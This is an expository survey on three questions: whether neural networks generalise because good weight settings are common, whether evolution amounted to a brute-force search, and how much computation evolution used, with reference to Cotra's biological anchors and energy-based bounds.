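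Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a related result about a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings of a large network that fit the training data. They call this rule the "dumbest possible" and infeasible in practice. If a much smaller network could also explain the data, the random pick will probably work on new data, given enough examples, because the large network has far more settings equivalent to the small network than settings that fit only by accident. For example, a network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has about ten million weights. If a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep can do the same job, the number of examples needed scales with the product of the two networks' widths and depths, which is 10 × 3 × 1,000 × 10, or 300,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

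### How much is due to gradient descent

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error, rather than by picking weights at random. The resulting networks often do well on new data even when they have enough weights to memorise their training data. One explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards weight settings that work on new data. Another, the volume hypothesis, is that no such bias is needed, because among all the settings that fit the training data, the ones that also work on new data fill much more of the space than the ones that don't.

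A method called guess-and-check tests this directly. The experimenter draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples, and measures its accuracy on new ones. In 2023 Chiang and colleagues reported that these networks did about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced part of that result to a poor choice of starting weights. Peleg and Hein used 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s as training data and collected 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. Guess-and-check networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images. Gradient descent reached 83.6% with Chiang and colleagues' starting weights but 96.3% with standard ones. Chiang and colleagues' weights were so large that once a network classified the training images correctly, its measured error was close to zero, which left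 gradient descent almost nothing to correct. Peleg and Hein also found that making networks wider helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check, while adding layers hurt both.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified kind of network that reconstructs a table of numbers from partial measurements. It proves that, under certain conditions, guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. With more layers, it improves and eventually becomes perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the paper's experiments, so wide networks do need it in this setting.

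Other evidence supports the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to fit its training data but fail on other images, and found that the second occupied a smaller region of weight space. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the conflicting results came from different amounts of data. Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny training sets. Random answers to 600 images in ten categories would all be right about once in 10^600 tries. Real networks do better than random answers, but not nearly well enough to make guess-and-check practical at that size.

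Pakman and colleagues therefore used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It changes a few weights at a time and steers away from accuracy combinations it has already visited often. The more it has to steer away from a combination to visit them all equally often, the more networks have that combination. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1.

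With 30 training images of digits, the typical network that fitted them all classified 28.5% of new images correctly, compared with 58.7% for networks trained by gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank in the other networks tested too, but it remained at 600 images. The network's structure therefore seems to explain much of the success on new data, and a larger share as the training data grow, but gradient descent still contributes.

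Blind search would still take a lot of compute even if the volume hypothesis were completely correct. The hypothesis is about how common good networks are among those that fit the data, but a blind search samples from all networks, and almost none of them fit the data.

### Thickets around trained models

The density can be very different near a model that already works. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured it around language models after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They added a small random number to every weight and counted how often the altered copy did at least as well as the original on a given task.

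Gan and Isola tested 500 altered copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share that beat the original by a clear margin also grew with model size. They call the neighbourhood around a model a thicket when it is dense with such improved copies. Most copies were specialists, and those that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others.

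A density of 64% is less than one bit of selection, compared with 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M. The draws are centred on a model that pretraining has already found, so the 64% doesn't show that large language models are common among random networks. When Gan and Isola started from networks without pretraining, the results of random search stayed close to zero at every size.

What a model has already learned also affects whether random changes can improve it. In a small experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue simple curves, then tested them on a straight line. Random changes to an untrained network produced no useful continuations. Random changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced some good ones. A network trained only on straight lines was already so accurate that random changes couldn't improve it.

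Gan and Isola also turned random guessing into a training method. It generates thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, scores each on 200 problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. This raised a 3-billion-weight model from 79.8% to 87.1% on GSM8K, but some of the gain came only from better formatting. In one run that they examined more closely, 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the answer was now in the required format, while 12.3% became correct because the model had fixed an answer that was actually wrong.

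Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They instead gave each copy of a model a fixed set of random preferences for some tokens over others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for altering the weights of the same number of copies. Sampling several answers from the original model and taking a vote reached 77.7%. Much of the measured benefit comes from producing varied answers and combining them, though useful variants may well exist near the trained weights.

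Good variants are also harder to identify than the high densities suggest. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search with 300 altered copies per model and checked the 20 best on new GSM8K problems. On average, only a fifth of those 20 still beat the original, and for 6 of the 18 models none did. Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* (2026) compared ordinary random changes with changes along a few fixed directions, choosing the winners before looking at their test results. Across four rounds of Countdown tests, the restricted search won twice and lost twice. Choosing winners after seeing the test results gave better results, so better candidates were present, but the scores available beforehand didn't reliably identify them.

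Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, found one reason for this. When they ranked 200 altered copies by their scores on the selection problems, scores among the top copies rose from about 80% to 88%, but accuracy on the test problems stayed at about 68%, so the last eight points were luck. Scoring also takes a lot of compute, since testing 5,000 copies on 200 problems means generating a million answers.

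Large improvements may be rare even inside a thicket. Cendra and colleagues ran ten searches around a 3-billion-weight model that solved 15.5% of Countdown problems, using the scores of earlier copies to choose each new one. The best single copies averaged 19.7%, but one run found a copy that solved 34.5%. No later run found that region again, even when searching the same set of directions.

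## Whether evolution was a brute-force search

Evolution did not find human intelligence by brute force in the strict sense, though people often say it did. Offspring inherit almost all of their parents' DNA, so the genomes tested in one generation depend on which ones survived the last. But evolution has tested a vast number of organisms, and blind sampling on that scale might conceivably have produced a human genome anyway.

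### Baum's count

The computer scientist Eric Baum argued in his 2004 book *What Is Thought?* that evolution could not have been a brute-force search. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, report that Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Palermo's 2020 review of Baum's book gives the figure as about 10^35. There are about 10^(1.8 × 10^9) DNA sequences as long as the human genome, so all the organisms in history could have tried only a negligible share.

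Trying a negligible share of possible genomes might be enough if many different ones would work, so the argument depends on how common workable genomes are. About 10^40 blind tries, or 2^133, can be expected to find a target only if specifying it takes no more than about 133 bits. At two bits per DNA letter, that is enough to fix about 66 letters. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) gives the average length of a gene as about 1,000 letters in bacteria and about 3,000 in humans.

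Nobody knows exactly how many bits it takes to specify a working human genome, because much of the DNA could be different with little or no effect. According to Palermo, Baum guessed about 10 megabytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) gives a naive minimum of 49 megabytes, or 7% of the genome. Even at 10 megabytes, or 8 × 10^7 bits, a blind search would need about 10^(24,000,000) tries.

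The conclusion barely depends on the number of creatures. The low end of Baum's range must be too low, because Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus) alive today. If that many had been alive throughout the 3.5 billion years of life on Earth and had divided once a day, about 6 × 10^42 prokaryotes would have lived. That raises the limit from 133 bits to 142. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that Baum did not consider other planets, where life may have evolved without producing intelligence. A trillion trillion planets with as many organisms as Earth would add only 80 more bits.

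### Cumulative selection and a line from Hamlet

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the alternative in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. By coincidence, a blind search for this phrase would take about as many tries as Baum's highest estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived.

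Dawkins's program started with a random string, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase, and then copied that one. In the three runs Dawkins reported, it reached the phrase in 41 to 64 generations.

The number of tries is easy to calculate for a simpler version, which changes one randomly chosen position to a randomly chosen character and keeps the change only if it corrects a mistake. There are 28 × 27, or 756, possible changes. A random string has about 27 characters wrong, so at first about one change in 28 corrects a mistake. When one mistake is left, only one change in 756 does. The expected total is 756 × (1/27 + 1/26 + ... + 1/1), or about 2,900 tries.

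The search is this quick because the program already contains the target and rewards every correct letter. Dawkins warned that the fixed target was misleading, since evolution has no long-term goal. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces better at the moment, and many different genomes may reproduce better. Improvement can therefore be easier than in the example, but no particular result, such as intelligence, is guaranteed.

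Giving credit for single letters has a much larger effect on the number of tries. If the program gave credit only for complete words, finding METHINKS alone would take about 27^8, or 2.8 × 10^11, tries. If it gave credit only for the whole phrase, it would again need 10^40. How closely evolution resembles the letter-by-letter version depends on how often half-finished adaptations are useful.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared brute-force search, cumulative evolution and informed design in a model whose organisms are computer programs. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) reports that reaching an organism of N bits takes about 2^N mutations by brute-force search, between N^2 and N^3 by cumulative evolution, and about N if a designer that already knows the answer chooses the mutations. For N = 1,000, that is about 10^301 mutations for brute-force search,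 between a million and a billion for cumulative evolution, and 1,000 for informed design. The model's assumptions favor evolution, though, because they include a general test for programs that never stop, and no such test can exist.

### How much information selection can add

Selection can add information to a population's genes only as fast as differences in reproduction allow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have 16 children in a population that stays the same size. On average, only two of the children reproduce, so selection cuts the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits of information.

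The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made a much lower estimate in 1957. He calculated that replacing one gene variant with a better one requires a total number of deaths about 30 times the population size. If a tenth of each generation dies for this reason, a replacement takes about 300 generations. Fixing one DNA letter adds two bits of information, so Haldane's rate is about 0.007 bits per generation. He assumed that selection acts on each gene separately, so each death counts towards at most one replacement.

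In 1961 Motoo Kimura calculated that a species can gain at most one bit of information per generation, assuming that the population doubles in each generation and selection then halves it. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) defends a similar limit from a 1995 paper. If a pair has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is less than about log2(N/2) bits per generation. Worden counts only information that shows up in the organism. For example, if half of a species has blue eyes and half brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit. Worden concedes that the proof is not rigorous.

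The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

If genomes are G = 10,000 bits long and start out random, individuals have 5,000 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half average about 40 more good bits than the whole population. Sex reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the variation, so selection can add nearly 40 more in the next generation. Without sex, good bits that arise in different families can never combine in one individual, and when one family takes over, the others' gains are lost. In a large enough sexual population, a random genome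 of 10^8 bits would become perfect in roughly 20,000 generations.

Worden calls the assumption that good bits add up "absurd". How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme is missing. Worden concludes that fitness is at least a product of many terms rather than a sum.

However, multiplication alone doesn't change MacKay's result. If each good bit raises fitness by 1%, the individuals with the most good bits are still the fittest, and the same half survives. The objection is serious when parts are useless until all of them are present, as when the program scores only complete words. MacKay's model is therefore more plausible for adjusting an existing trait, such as height, than for building a new protein.

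Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that does not require fitness to be additive. They compare how a population would probably evolve with and without selection, and measure the difference in bits. This difference grows by at most k × N × C per generation, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction with selection on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures how unequally individuals reproduce. If half the population has all the offspring, C is one bit. Kimura's limit in that case is one bit per generation, so the new limit is N or 2N times higher.

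The extra factor comes from chance. In a finite population, a new variant can spread or vanish by luck, and a slight advantage shifts the odds at very little cost. Kimura's and Worden's models leave out this kind of luck. Hledík and colleagues show that forcing a variant through the whole population in one generation yields only one bit per unit of cost, while very weak selection can yield up to N bits. In one simulation, a population of 40 had 1,000 genes, each with a good version that raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained 88 bits of information, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation.

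Nervous systems first appeared roughly 600 million years ago. If generations in the human line have averaged one year since then, Kimura's limit allows a gain of at most 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes. That is enough for either of the estimates of the genome's content given above. The other models give very different totals:

| Model | Main assumption | Bits per generation, at most | Over 600 million generations |
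|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | Each death counts towards one gene | 0.007 | 4 × 10^6 |
| Kimura | Population doubles, then selection halves it | 1 | 6 × 10^8 |
| Worden | Four offspring per pair | 1 | 6 × 10^8 |
| MacKay, without sex | Good bits add up | about 1 | 6 × 10^8 |
| MacKay, with sex | Good bits add up, G = 10^8 | about 4,000 at first | the whole model genome |
| Hledík and colleagues | N = 10,000, k = 2, C = 0.03 | 600 | 3.6 × 10^11 |

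The last total is sixty times what the human genome can hold, so that limit is hardly a constraint over such a long period. Hledík and colleagues calculate that information equal to a tenth of the genome could accumulate in a million generations, but they doubt that this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

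Even on Haldane's figures, cumulative selection gains far more than the 133 bits available to a blind search. Its limit grows in proportion to the number of generations, while a blind search gains only one bit each time the number of creatures doubles.

Worden expects the human brain to gain less than one bit of design information per generation. Over two million years of 20-year generations, that is under 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, so Worden concludes that human brains contain very little new design information compared with what mammals already had. This conclusion depends on Worden's model, because the limit of Hledík and colleagues would allow far more.

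Mutation also destroys information, so some of the selection in a population only preserves what is already there. Mammals pick up about 10^-8 errors per DNA letter per generation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* recounts Yudkowsky's argument that if selection supplies about one bit per generation and every harmful mutation takes one death to remove, mammals can maintain at most 10^8 meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues find such a limit only where selection is strong or there is no sex. With weak selection on many freely recombining genes, a population of 10,000 could in theory maintain about 10^12 bits per unit of cost, far more than the genome's 6 × 10^9.

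### When evolution is fast and when it is slow

A speed limit is only a maximum, and a population may gain nothing if no improvement is within reach. Chatterjee and colleagues studied how long an asexual population takes to find a new function that depends on a sequence of L letters. In their basic model, any sequence close enough to an ideal one works and all others are equally fit, so selection can't guide the search until it succeeds.

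Since DNA has four letters, a random sequence differs from the ideal at about three quarters of its positions. If a sequence still works with that many differences, the search time grows only as a power of its length, L. If it works only with fewer, the time grows exponentially, even when the search starts just a few mutations from the target, because a sequence near the target has many more ways to drift away from it than towards it. For example, if a sequence of 1,000 letters works when at least half of them match the ideal, only about one random sequence in 10^64 works. By comparison, bacteria dividing every 20 minutes since life began would have gone through about 10^14 generations.

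Running many searches in parallel doesn't solve the problem unless the number of searches is also exponential. Recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to L. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that the search can still take exponential time when many targets are scattered at random, each surrounded by a region where selection helps.

They propose that evolution avoids this by starting repeatedly from something that almost works. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy can change while the original keeps working. Suppose a copy of 1,000 letters needs two particular changes to gain a new function. Each letter can change to three others, so there are 3,000 possible mutations. The chance that the next two are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or 1 in 4.5 million. Most copies mutate in other ways and never gain the function, but a population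 that keeps producing new copies needs only a few million attempts. Gan and Isola's random changes to trained language models succeeded for much the same reason, since they stayed close to something that already worked.

Blind search can still find some functions. In 1993 David Bartel and Jack Szostak isolated new ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, from a pool of about 10^15 random sequences, so those functions must take no more than about 50 bits of selection. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that processes like this can work for short sequences, but not as a general solution for long ones. Strict brute force may therefore have helped produce the first useful molecules. Random mutation is also biased towards simple structures, even before selection has any effect.

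Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability (2009) is about which behaviours evolution can learn. An organism has to respond correctly to many combinations of conditions, for example by making a protein when certain chemicals are present. Its fitness is how often it responds correctly. Valiant calls a class of behaviours evolvable if random variation and selection can get close to the best response without the number of generations or the population size growing faster than a power of the size of the problem. Under some distributions of conditions, rules of the form "respond when A, B and C are all present" are evolvable, because a rule that leaves out C is still right more often than chance.

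For other rules, being nearly correct brings no advantage. Suppose the correct response depends on whether an odd number of certain chemicals is present. If the conditions are random, a rule that tracks the wrong set of chemicals is right exactly half the time, even if only one chemical in the set is wrong. Selection can't favor sets that are closer to the correct one, so Valiant's theory classes such rules as not evolvable. With 100 chemicals, there are 2^100 possible sets to try.

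*Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) notes that Valiant's theory is equivalent to a restricted kind of machine learning that uses statistics about how well a rule performs rather than individual examples. It objects that the theory does not use the language and concepts of biologists.

Biologists more often picture genomes as points on a landscape, where height is fitness and neighbouring points are one mutation apart. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* explains that a landscape can have several peaks only if it contains pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but beneficial together. Biologists traditionally worried that a population would climb the nearest peak and get stuck there, even if another peak was higher.

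*Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that a population may be unable to reach even the nearest fitness peak in any reasonable time. This can happen on landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill path to it from every point. In an example with six genes, the peak is two mutations away, but a population that always takes the most beneficial mutation needs 14 steps to reach it. In a version with 120 genes, the route has about 2 × 10^18 steps, which would take longer than the age of the universe at one step per second.

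Kaznatcheev's result for landscapes with many peaks covers every possible evolutionary process, including those that accept harmful mutations or recombine genes. It assumes a standard but unproved conjecture that some problems of finding a local optimum have no fast algorithm. It also concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show that hard landscapes are common in nature. Experiments on yeast suggest that both easy and hard ones may exist. Puchta and colleagues tested 981 single mutations in one gene and found none that improved fitness, so the gene seems to be at a peak. Li and colleagues tested 207 mutations in another gene and found two that clearly improved fitness.

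A hard landscape may have helped as well as hindered the evolution of intelligence, because a population that can't reach a peak never runs out of possible improvements. Kaznatcheev uses this to explain why the fitness of *E. coli* has kept rising in long laboratory experiments, though the gains have shrunk.

The difficulty also depends on how the work is divided between evolution and the organism's own learning. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines three theories in which evolution equips minds with efficient shortcuts or specialised modules for choosing what to do. It finds that no process of random variation and selection could reliably evolve these shortcuts or modules in a reasonable time. Selecting for general-purpose problem-solving is tractable, because evolution then leaves most of the hard work to the organism's learning. Even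 so, other obstacles could have made general intelligence unlikely to evolve.

Both kinds of formal result assume a fixed search space, but evolution also changes the space. Animal genomes are about twice as large as those of their closest single-celled relatives, and *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* argues that searching a fixed space is a poor description of how animals originated. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* suggests that the search space also changed when cells with nuclei appeared. On this account, longer proteins became too hard to find. Average protein length levelled off while genes continued to grow, mostly by adding DNA that regulates proteins rather than encoding them.

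### What remains of the phrase

Evolution was not a brute-force search in the strict sense. Selection preserved useful changes, and new variants arose near genomes that already worked. But evolution had no way to analyze a failure and work out a correction. When an animal dies young, nothing identifies the gene at fault, and the next mutations occur without regard to what would help.

Evolution doesn't plan ahead either. A human designer can make a product temporarily worse to rebuild it, but selection by itself can't favour an intermediate step that lowers fitness, as *Genetic complementation fosters evolvability in complex fitness landscapes* points out. Getting past such a step takes luck or some other process. Evolution also wasn't directed towards intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that in many environments these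 drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

Evolution was brute force in the looser sense that it made an enormous number of tests with no understanding, which is what people usually mean by the term. If Kimura's limit is roughly right, a population of 10,000 has to produce 20,000 young to gain one bit, which a single well-chosen yes-or-no test could supply. Many of evolution's tests also repeat mutations that have been lethal every time before.

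The number of creatures that have lived is therefore weak evidence of how rare intelligent genomes are. Baum's 10^40 creatures would imply that finding intelligence takes about 133 bits of selection only if evolution had sampled genomes blindly. Intelligent genomes could be rarer by hundreds of millions of bits, and evolution could still have reached one with the same number of creatures if there were enough useful intermediate steps.

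## How much computation evolution used

The number of organisms that have lived can still help us estimate how much computation it would take to repeat evolution's search. Each organism's life is one evaluation in that search, so the estimate requires the number of lives and the computation in each. Nobody can measure the computation in a life directly, because animals don't do floating-point arithmetic. Any figure in FLOP depends on a model that translates something animals do, such as passing signals between neurons, into arithmetic.

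Estimates differ partly because they count different parts of nature as computation. The narrowest count only nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom defend this choice by arguing that engineers can skip much of what evolution had to do. For example, much of evolution's search may have gone into the molecules that supply cells with energy, which engineers don't need because computers run on electricity. A wider count would include what all cells do with their genes. Baum thought some of evolution's earlier work was relevant to AI, because the way genomes are organised may help evolution find good designs. The widest count would add the air, water, soil and other organisms that helped determine which animals survived.

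Simulating a process can also take far more computation than the process itself. A stone falls without calculating anything, but a computer has to do arithmetic to predict where it will land. Ahuja and Schmidt note in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* that critics of these estimates don't clearly separate the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to simulate it.

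### Shulman and Bostrom's count of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin their neuron count with insects, which dominate animal life on land. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee almost a million, but most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They assume that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which is probably too many, and get 10^24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and small crustaceans, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Humans accounted for less than a ten-millionth of that total before farming, when there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each.

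If 10^25 neurons were active for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, a computer simulating them all in one year would have to run a billion times faster than real time. Its required speed, in operations per second, would therefore be 10^25 × 10^9 × the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second.

The amount of computation needed to simulate neurons depends on how detailed the simulation is. Some models save computation by treating a group of neurons as one unit. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, and multicompartmental models do something similar for many separate segments of each neuron.

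| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run, in FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in groups, cheapest version | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental, most detailed version | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), the speed a machine would need to finish in a year. Multiplying by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total number of operations. A machine that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed, but it would do the same number of operations. Comparing the published range directly with a total, such as Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, understates Shulman and Bostrom's estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude.

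The low end of the published range also seems to contain an error. The least demanding neuron models mentioned use 1 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the 1,000 FLOP/s for a very simple neuron, which puts the low end at 10^34 FLOP/s. A low end of 10^31 would require each neuron to use only one operation every 17 minutes. The corrected range is therefore 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP in total.

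The correction supports their conclusion that a century of progress in hardware would not be enough to repeat evolution this way. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they assumed that computing power grows tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would just about reach the printed figure of 10^31 but fall short of the corrected 10^34 by a factor of a thousand.

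### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) needed a similar figure to forecast when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation required using several biological quantities as anchors. One is the computation evolution used, and the others start from the human brain, the genome or a human lifetime. The evolution anchor is the largest, and Cotra gave it a weight of about 10%.

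The estimate multiplies three numbers:

- **Time.** Animals split from their single-celled relatives about 6 × 10^8 years ago, and nearly all animals have neurons. Cotra rounds this to 10^16 seconds.
- **Population.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, or roundworms, are alive today. Cotra assumes that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any time.
- **Computation per animal.** Cotra assumes that each of these animals performed about as much computation as a nematode, at 10^4 FLOP/s.

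All the animals alive at one time then perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and over 10^16 seconds they perform 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra uses nematodes because small animals, unlike large-brained ones, have been numerous throughout this period. Today's 7 billion or so humans, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as all the nematodes. But with a population of 10^7, humans would have performed only 10^22 FLOP/s. Over 300,000 years, that would total about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor.

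The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure of 10^4 FLOP/s works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron.

| Change to Cotra's inputs | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 10^41 |
| 600 million years, without rounding | 2 × 10^41 |
| A billion years | 3 × 10^41 |
| 10^20 animals alive at a time | 10^40 |
| 10^22 animals alive at a time | 10^42 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons added, at 33 FLOP/s each | 4 × 10^41 |
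| 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron | 3 × 10^42 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 4 × 10^45 |

The length of time barely affects the total. The population could change it by a factor of ten either way, and the model of the neuron could change it by far more. The two estimates are much closer if they use the same neuron model. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons over a billion years would perform about 10^43 FLOP. This is a hundred times Cotra's figure, because Shulman and Bostrom count about 33 times as many neurons and about three times as many seconds.

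The uncertainty about neurons also affects estimates for the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a report by Joe Carlsmith in which estimates of the brain's computation range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra's figures for humans and nematodes both come to roughly one to ten FLOP/s per synapse, the connection between two neurons. If the nematode figure scales with the human one, Carlsmith's range would put the evolution anchor between 10^38 and 7 × 10^47 FLOP.

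The estimate also depends on which animals are counted. Cotra calls the nematode-sized creatures our "average ancestor", but 10^21 is about the number of all nematodes alive today, and most of them belong to species with no human descendants. If we counted only the species in the human line, and these had averaged a trillion worm-sized animals, the total would be 10^32 FLOP. The other animals could be counted because they were the predators, prey and competitors of our ancestors, and so were part of the test, but that is also a reason to count the environment.

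Cotra says that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly and had spent less time thinking about this anchor than about any of the others. She spread the requirement over a wide distribution centred on 10^41. She estimated a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computation than the anchor suggests, given the methods of 2020, and thought 25% would also be defensible.

Cotra's own text puts the evolution anchor at 10^41 FLOP, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on the forecast, gives 10^45 and describes this as the number of calculations in the brains of all animals throughout evolution. The figure of 10^45 also appears in discussions of the anchor, where it comes from a calculation about energy by the researcher Ege Erdil. Alexander also agrees with the assumption that all animals other than nematodes are negligible, but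 Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high count of insect neurons is about three times the number in 10^21 nematodes.

### Estimates from energy

Erdil uses energy to estimate an upper limit on evolution's computation, which avoids having to count animals. Computation takes energy, nearly all the energy available to life comes from the sun, and physicists know how much sunlight reaches Earth. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least k × T × ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Dividing the solar energy that reaches Earth by this minimum gives the limit on the number of bit erasures.

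Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the budget would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then reduces this number for four reasons:

1. Earth's surface is at about 300 K, so each erasure takes 100 times as much energy.
2. Each FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
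3. Real physical systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times the minimum energy.
4. Only between a hundredth and a thousandth of Earth's energy goes into evolution.

These reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The stated ranges give a billion-year total between 10^43 and 10^46.

*Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives a simple Landauer limit of about 10^-19 joules for a 32-bit floating-point operation, while recent Nvidia chips use about 10^-11. A billion years of Earth's energy budget is 4 × 10^33 joules, enough for about 4 × 10^44 FLOP on these chips. Erdil's estimate is therefore close to what modern chips could do in a billion years if they ran on all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

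Ahuja and Schmidt thought this limit was still too high, because living things are much less efficient than Landauer's principle allows, so they used the efficiency of a human instead. One version divides the energy a person eats by the computation their brain performs, and the other uses only the energy that goes to the brain. They assumed that humans get more computation from a joule than Earth does on average, since much of the sunlight is reflected or only warms the air. If so, treating all the energy as if humans had used it gives an upper bound.

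| Method | Upper bound, FLOP | Best guess, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6.19 × 10^46 | 6.19 × 10^41 |
| Energy used by the brain | 6.07 × 10^40 | 8.67 × 10^37 |
| Energy in a person's food | 1.79 × 10^40 | 1.79 × 10^37 |

Ahuja and Schmidt suggest replacing Cotra's 10^41 with the last upper bound, 1.79 × 10^40. They also give it as 1.67 × 10^40 in their table of results and round it to 2 × 10^40 in their published summary, but these differences are trivial. People who cite 1.79 × 10^40 as a revised estimate are citing the most that Ahuja and Schmidt think is likely, which is a thousand times their best guess.

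The bound is also less firm than the physics suggests. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, 4 × 10^33 joules would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP, over a million times their upper bound for this method, so their calculation must include further large reductions, which they leave to a separate spreadsheet. The result depends on those reductions at least as much as on the amount of sunlight. It also depends on how much computation the brain does, for which published estimates differ by more than nine orders of magnitude.

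Ahuja and Schmidt themselves are unsure whether decay, extinction or the loss of a gene from a population should count as information processing. They also warn that a simulation may use more energy than the process it simulates, so Earth's energy budget doesn't limit the energy needed to rerun evolution on computers.

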